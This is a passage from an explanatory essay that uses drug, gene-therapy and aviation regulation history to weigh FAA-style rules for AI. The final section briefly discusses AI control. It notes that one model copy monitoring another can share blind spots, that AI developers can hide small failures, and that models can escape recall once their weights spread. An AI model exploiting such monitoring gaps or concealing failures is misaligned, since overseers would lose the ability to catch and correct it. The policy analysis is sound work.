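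*Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* reaches a similar conclusion, estimating that each country loses more the longer approval takes. In Uganda, a one-year delay to an improved cooking banana would cost consumers about $35 million, and a ten-year delay $293 million. Wesseler helped write all these studies, so they are not independent, and economists with other assumptions might find smaller losses. But even small losses would outweigh the benefits of a delay that makes nobody safer.

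### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy, which treats disease by giving patients working genes, harmed some early patients. Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a liver disease that he controlled with diet and drugs. In September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a corrective gene inside an adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* notes that two monkeys had developed similar fatal liver damage in earlier tests. The consent form Gelsinger signed did not mention the monkeys.

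A second scare followed in Europe, where doctors used a retrovirus to treat boys born without a working immune system. A retrovirus inserts its genes into a patient's DNA, and in some boys it switched on a gene that causes cancer. According to *Gene Therapy for Retinal Degenerative Diseases*, five of 20 patients developed leukaemia within two to six years, and one of the five died. In January 2003 the FDA halted American trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells, and it eased the ban that April (*DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*).

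Gelsinger could have kept managing his disease without the experiment, but the boys would probably have died in infancy without treatment. For those with no well-matched donor, the alternative to gene therapy was a bone marrow transplant that a quarter or more of such children did not survive. Although the gene therapy caused cancer at an alarming rate, it may still have been the safest choice for some of these boys.

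By a widely used count, the number of new trials worldwide fell by about a quarter between 1999 and 2003 and had recovered by 2006. *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* exaggerates the fall in research when it describes the field as coming more or less to a halt after these cases. Commercial investors stayed away for longer, partly out of fear, but also because biotechnology shares had crashed in 2000 and a decade of trials had produced few successes.

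### Where the safer viruses came from

The treatments that eventually succeeded mostly used different viruses. Researchers delivering genes directly into the body turned to adeno-associated virus (AAV), which usually provokes a milder immune reaction than adenovirus and rarely inserts itself into a patient's DNA. For blood stem cells, researchers redesigned retroviruses to make them less likely to switch on neighbouring genes.

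*Gene Therapy Strategies Targeting Aging-Related Diseases* reports that Gelsinger's death prompted a thorough study of gene therapy's risks. The best example is the work of James Wilson, who led the Pennsylvania trial. After the FDA stopped his human trials, his laboratory focused on finding better viruses for delivering genes and discovered several new types of AAV. One of them, AAV9, carries the gene in Zolgensma, which the FDA approved in 2019 to treat a fatal muscle-wasting disease.

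But AAV therapy predated the alarm. Scientists had turned the virus into a gene carrier in the 1980s, and doctors were already testing it in patients when Gelsinger died. The scare seems to have redirected effort towards this safer design, much as the CT scare revived iterative reconstruction. It may also have delayed the resulting treatments. In 2001 researchers used AAV to restore sight to dogs with an inherited form of blindness, but the FDA did not approve the human version, Luxturna, until December 2017. Nobody knows how much sooner it would have arrived without the scare, because researchers also had to learn how to make the virus reliably and prove that the treatment worked in people.

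AAV turned out to be safer only at lower doses. *Safety of Adeno-Associated Viral Vectors in Gene Therapy* warns of serious and sometimes fatal complications at doses of at least 50 trillion virus particles per kilogram of body weight. Doctors may need doses that high to reach large tissues such as muscle. Elevidys, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy made by the company Sarepta, uses 133 trillion per kilogram. In 2025, two teenage boys died of liver failure after receiving it, as did a man in a trial of a related treatment.

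Sarepta's shares collapsed, and the company cut more than a third of its staff. The FDA asked it to stop supplying Elevidys, then let it resume supply for boys who could still walk, and later added its strongest warning to the label. The FDA's response was much narrower than the 2003 suspension of a whole class of trials. Elevidys was a weak case for accepting risk, because its main trial had missed its primary goal and a senior FDA official had overruled the agency's reviewers to approve it.

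### What the 1962 drug law cost

For decades, critics have accused the FDA of approving dangerous drugs too quickly and useful ones too slowly. Its modern powers came out of the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve it without more evidence that it was safe. In 1962 the scandal helped Congress pass a law that required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

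So fear of an unsafe drug led mainly to a new requirement to prove that drugs work, although the law also tightened control of trials. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones. He estimated the net loss as equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases. The number of entirely new drugs fell from an average of 42 a year between 1951 and 1962 to 16 a year between 1963 and 1970.

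Peltzman's comparison counts the effects of other changes at about the same time as effects of the law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas later compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen as much as the British one without the law, then the law roughly halved it, which is still a large loss. But when the FDA reviewed older drugs under the new standard, it found that about 30% of them did not work as their makers had claimed.

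### Faster review and more side effects

By the late 1980s many drugs reached Europeans years before Americans, and AIDS patients were protesting the delay. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. The agency hired more reviewers and accepted deadlines. These fees create the kind of link that Huang's argument depends on, because more investment in drugs automatically pays for more reviewers.

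Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even when they blamed faster review for every drug later withdrawn for safety reasons, they put the harm at no more than about 56,000 years. Drug makers gained $11 billion to $13 billion, which increased the reward for developing new drugs. So faster review seems to have been good for both investment and health.

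The economist Mary Olson found that drugs the FDA reviewed more quickly went on to have more reports of serious side effects, including deaths. This may be partly because those drugs went to sicker patients, since the FDA speeds up review for dangerous diseases, though Olson tried to adjust for such differences. Her findings and Philipson's can both be right. Faster review gives regulators less time to study a drug, so the drug may harm more of its users, but faster review can still save lives overall because patients get the drug sooner. In that case, what we earlier called unit safety gets worse while total harm falls.

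The painkiller Vioxx casts doubt on the size of that benefit. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 30% of the lower number died and each lost five years of life, the loss would be 132,000 years, more than twice Philipson and colleagues' upper bound for all withdrawn drugs. With 140,000 cases, a death rate of 40% and ten years lost per death, it would be 560,000 years, which exceeds their highest estimate of the benefit.

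Yet speed was only part of the problem with Vioxx. The FDA approved it in 1999 after a six-month review, and a large trial revealed its danger to the heart the following year. A slower review might have caught the danger. But Merck, the manufacturer, kept selling the drug until 2004, so many of its victims took it after the warning appeared. Until 2002, the law barred the FDA from spending its user fees on monitoring drugs already on sale. An AI regulator funded by fees for testing models before release could similarly fail to monitor them afterward.

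COVID-19 vaccines show that approval can be fast without weaker testing. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that their accelerated approval in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. Fear of the disease led governments to order hundreds of millions of doses in advance, so companies could build production lines while trials with tens of thousands of volunteers were still running. Regulators kept monitoring the vaccines once they were in use, and in April 2021 the United States paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for ten days after finding six cases of a rare blood clot among nearly seven million recipients. Most people could still get vaccinated during the pause because two other vaccines were available.

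## Aviation: crashes, profits and regulation

Air travel has become far safer while growing enormously, and both sides of the AI debate can cite this as evidence. Huang's side can credit better technology and a growing industry that could pay for it, while his opponents can credit some of the strictest safety rules in any industry, which frightened passengers and politicians helped to create.

### Deaths per boarding

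Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra measured the worldwide risk of flying as the number of passenger deaths per boarding. This shows how likely someone holding a boarding pass is to die on the flight. The figures come from MIT's *Study* (2024) and include deliberate attacks as well as accidents:

| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
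| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk per passenger fell by a factor of 39, and total deaths fell too. Around 1970, airlines carried roughly 350 million passengers a year, which meant about 1,000 deaths a year at the risk of that time. In 2025 they carried nearly 5 billion, according to ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Organization analysis reveals major priorities for air transport safety* (2026). That year 387 people died, compared with the roughly 14,000 who would have died at the old risk.

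A single year's total is a poor guide to the trend. The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes* reports that fatal crashes fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose above 2024's total of 296 because one crash killed 260 people. ICAO (2025) counted 72 deaths in 2023. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), defines accidents differently and counted eight fatal ones in 2025. Its five-year rate fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

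Barnett and Reig Torra also divided countries into three groups by safety record. In 2018–2022, passengers in the third group died at 36.5 times the rate of those in the first. Some of that gap is inevitable, because they used safety records to form the groups. But airlines everywhere fly many of the same aircraft models, so better aircraft can't explain most of the gap. The countries in the first group are mostly rich and have strong regulators. The group also includes China, which is much poorer than the United States, so wealth is probably not the whole explanation.

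### Rules that followed crashes

On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. The planes were in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots had to spot and avoid other aircraft themselves. Officials already knew that air traffic control was out of date, but the crash turned the problem into a public scandal, and Congress provided more money for radar and controllers.

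Separate authorities still controlled military and civilian aircraft. In the spring of 1958, two collisions between airliners and military jets killed 61 people. The day after the second, Senator Mike Monroney introduced the bill that became the Federal Aviation Act. The act created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and gave it control of the airspace that military and civilian aircraft shared. Passenger jets were about to enter service, so some reform was probably coming anyway, but the crashes made it urgent.

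A manufacturer must satisfy the FAA that a new design is safe before airlines can carry passengers in it. Any failure that could destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test a prototype for that long, so engineers rely on backups that fail independently. If each of two systems fails once in 100,000 hours, and neither failure makes the other more likely, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours.

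When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975. It cannot write rules or fine anyone, so it has no regulations of its own to defend and can freely criticise the FAA. Investigation is much weaker in some other countries. IATA found that governments had completed the reports that international rules require for only 63% of accidents between 2019 and 2023, and for 19% of those in Africa.

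Confidential reporting grew out of another failure to share a warning. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood a landing clearance and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood a similar clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976, NASA began collecting confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and controllers. NASA removes the names, and the FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations that people report within ten days. A similar system might encourage AI companies to disclose more of their failures.

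Alarm also sped up the use of safety equipment. In 1986, a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people. The FAA was already developing a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft, and the following year Congress required airliners to carry it.

Collecting warnings prevents accidents only if someone acts on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators later found records of more than 15,000 close approaches between airliners and helicopters in the area over about three years. The FAA had the data but did not close the dangerous helicopter route until after the crash.

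### What a crash costs the company

If fear disciplined airlines through the market, investors and passengers would punish those that crashed. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) tested this with American crashes. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reports that after 62 fatal accidents with passengers aboard, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.5% within two days, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars.

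Passengers reacted weakly as well. Borenstein and Zimmerman found almost no loss of demand before 1978, when the government still controlled fares and routes. After 13 later crashes, airlines lost an average of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, though the estimate is imprecise. In *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, Moses and Savage estimate the lost sales at about $40 million for an average airline, compared with a $4.5 million loss for shareholders. Investors may have expected airlines to recover the money, or the estimate of lost sales may be too high.

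These losses are small compared with the harm crashes cause. If a crash kills 100 people and society values each life at $2 million in 1990 dollars, the deaths alone cost $200 million, about 17 times the average loss to shareholders. Insurance covers most of an airline's direct costs, so a crash can kill many people without doing the company severe financial damage.

Aircraft makers sometimes lose more. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) found an average loss of $21.3 million after fatal crashes that raised doubts about the aircraft itself. That average is strongly affected by one case, the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago in May 1979, which killed 273 people. The plane's maker, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its market value in four days, and its shares fell by another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10. Passengers showed no lasting reluctance to fly on the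 DC-10, so investors may have worried more about regulation than about losing customers.

Rose points out that a small reaction does not prove that the market is lax. People already expect an occasional crash, so they may learn little about an airline from one accident. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* offers another reason. Passengers can't easily tell which large airline is safer, and an airline that advertised its safety would remind them that planes crash. Savage cites a study in Taiwan in which a crash also reduced demand for rival airlines by about 5%. Airlines therefore have a reason to want their competitors to be safe, as nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island.

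Fear may have made flying safer mainly by creating demand for safety across the whole industry. Savage describes a survey of 30 risks in which people dreaded commercial flying more than handguns or motorcycles. In the year to September 1989, *The New York Times* ran 51 front-page stories about the dangers of airliners and seven about cancer. Rose suggests at the end of her paper that this preoccupation "may provide the ultimate explanation for the high safety standards" of American airlines. The idea is plausible, but she did not test it.

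### Do poorer airlines crash more?

Research on airlines' profits also supports Huang's argument. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, which is roughly profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. A crash can reduce an airline's profits, so using the previous year's margin avoided creating a false link between low profits and accidents.

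In her main model, a rise of *m* in the operating margin multiplies the accident rate by

e^(−0.969 × *m*)

A typical increase of 7.6 percentage points (*m* = 0.076) therefore cuts accidents by about 7%, from 3.4 to 3.2 per million departures. The effect was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it is unlikely that good managers simply produce both profits and safety. More likely, airlines short of money spend less on maintenance, training or newer aircraft, much as indebted firms let workplace injuries rise.

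Low profits seem to raise the risk of accidents mainly at smaller airlines. Rose found no clear effect at the largest ones, perhaps because they can borrow more easily or because the FAA watches them more closely. If the FAA's oversight is the reason, good regulation can protect safety even when money is short.

The average effect is also modest. Barnett estimates that the risk of dying on a flight has been falling by about 7% a year, so a typical drop in profits would undo about a year of an airline's progress. Rose estimates a larger but much less certain effect on fatal accidents, an increase of more than 15% when the profit margin falls by 5 percentage points.

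Later studies had mixed results. Savage reports that Raghavan and Rhoades found much the same pattern in American data up to 2002. In Canada, however, smaller airlines with higher margins had more accidents, although those that spent more on maintenance had fewer. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 American airlines and found that accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's target. Airlines far below their targets were safer, according to BYU, which doesn't fit well with the idea that financial trouble causes crashes. Managers may be most tempted to cut corners when a target is just within reach.

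*Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents* (Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez, 2024) examined 94 American airlines from 1991 to 2018. More profitable airlines were less likely to have any accident in a given quarter, but more likely to have several if they had one. Their accidents killed fewer people. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* (Khadivar, Murphy and Walker, 2024) covered 372 airlines in 70 countries and found that profitable airlines had fewer accidents. These findings partly support Rose's result, but the link between profit and safety is too complex and unreliable to predict that any fall in investment will make flying more dangerous.

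In 1978, Congress deregulated airline fares and routes but left the safety rules in place. Critics feared that American airlines, now competing on price, would save money on safety. Rose reports that accidents per million departures at the established airlines instead fell by 54% between 1970–1978 and 1979–1985, and accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71%.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

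Boeing had plenty of money when it built the 737 MAX. Between 2013 and early 2019, it spent more than $40 billion buying back its own shares. But it lacked time, because its European rival Airbus had begun selling a more efficient version of the A320. In 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, decided to buy the new Airbus. Boeing responded by putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new aircraft.

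The larger engines sat further forward and changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing had judged that a failure would not be catastrophic because pilots would correct it within seconds. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and resisted simulator training, which would have made the plane less attractive to airlines.

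The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Boeing made the MCAS software more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157 people.

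More investment would not have prevented these deaths unless Boeing had spent it differently. Comparing the two sensors was a cheap improvement, but Boeing made it only after the crashes. Competition had made the company less willing to do anything that would delay the aircraft or require more pilot training. This resembles the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a developer gives up some safety to stay ahead.

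Fear eventually forced regulators to act. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. American airlines could not fly it again for 20 months, and Boeing lost around $20 billion. As with the DC-10, the heaviest penalty came from regulators grounding the plane. In 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegating certification work to manufacturers.

### Driving instead of flying

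Fear of flying can also lead to deaths when people drive instead. Many Americans did so after terrorists hijacked four airliners on 11 September 2001. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 extra road deaths over the following year, several times the number of passengers who died on the four planes. Garrick Blalock and two other economists estimated 327 extra road deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in total.

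These estimates depend on how many people would have died on the roads anyway. Another group of researchers found little sign of extra driving and blamed stress for a rise in road deaths in the Northeast. Though the total is uncertain, anyone who replaced a long flight with a long drive took a greater risk.

Safety measures, like fear, can increase road deaths by discouraging people from flying. In a separate study, Blalock and his colleagues estimated that new baggage screening caused more than 100 road deaths this way in the last three months of 2002. The Cato Institute makes a similar argument about safety rules that raise fares. In its hypothetical example, a 10% rise in fares increases driving by 2%, which would add roughly 800 deaths to the 40,000 or so that occur on the roads each year. The real number would probably be far smaller, because most driving is short trips that nobody would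 make by plane.

Cheaper flying reduces road deaths by drawing people out of their cars. One study estimated that airline deregulation prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year this way. Rose thought the estimate implausibly large, but calculated that even a fifth of the implied shift from driving to flying would save more than 300 lives a year.

### Could an FAA for AI work?

In June 2026, Amodei proposed FAA-style rules for AI. Qualified outsiders would test models built with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or withdraw models that failed. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

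The proposal went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. The computing threshold would exempt most of the startups Huang worries about.

Amodei would let either a government agency or private organisations do the testing, with the government authorising and inspecting the private ones. The MAX shows why the details of such arrangements matter. If labs could choose and pay their own testers, lenient testers would win more business. If the government did the testing, it would need to hire experts whom the labs can pay far more. Amodei also warns that fixed safety requirements can go out of date. He says that in Anthropic's own policies, rules that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the effort while larger risks go unnoticed.

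The hardest part of aviation to copy is its supply of small failures. In Rose's data from the 1980s, large American airlines had about 87 reported incidents per million departures but only three accidents, so investigators had many chances to fix a problem before it killed anyone. Crashes are also impossible to hide, and the damage they do is limited. The worst, a 1977 runway collision in Tenerife, killed 583 people. AI developers have small failures to study too, but they can hide them much more easily. The catastrophe that Amodei fears might be the first of its kind and far too large to learn from.

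The arithmetic behind aircraft certification is also hard to apply to AI, because it works only if backups fail independently. A developer who uses one copy of a model to monitor another cannot assume that, since both copies may miss the same errors. Regulators can ground every aircraft of one type, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are on thousands of private computers.

Aviation offers a better precedent for testing AI before release. The FAA requires test pilots to fly unproven aircraft over open water or thinly populated areas. Similar limits on where labs may run untested agents, and what those agents can access, would address dangers like the Hugging Face attack.

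Amodei himself expects the comparison to break down. He writes that the most powerful systems may soon look less like aircraft than like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and may need stricter controls. He also rejects the industry's view that AI merely needs better marketing, because he thinks people "correctly perceive that its risks are real". Airline passengers' fear was exaggerated but useful, because it helped produce independent investigators and a regulator that could ground planes. It also did harm in 2001, when it led people to drive instead of fly, which was more dangerous.
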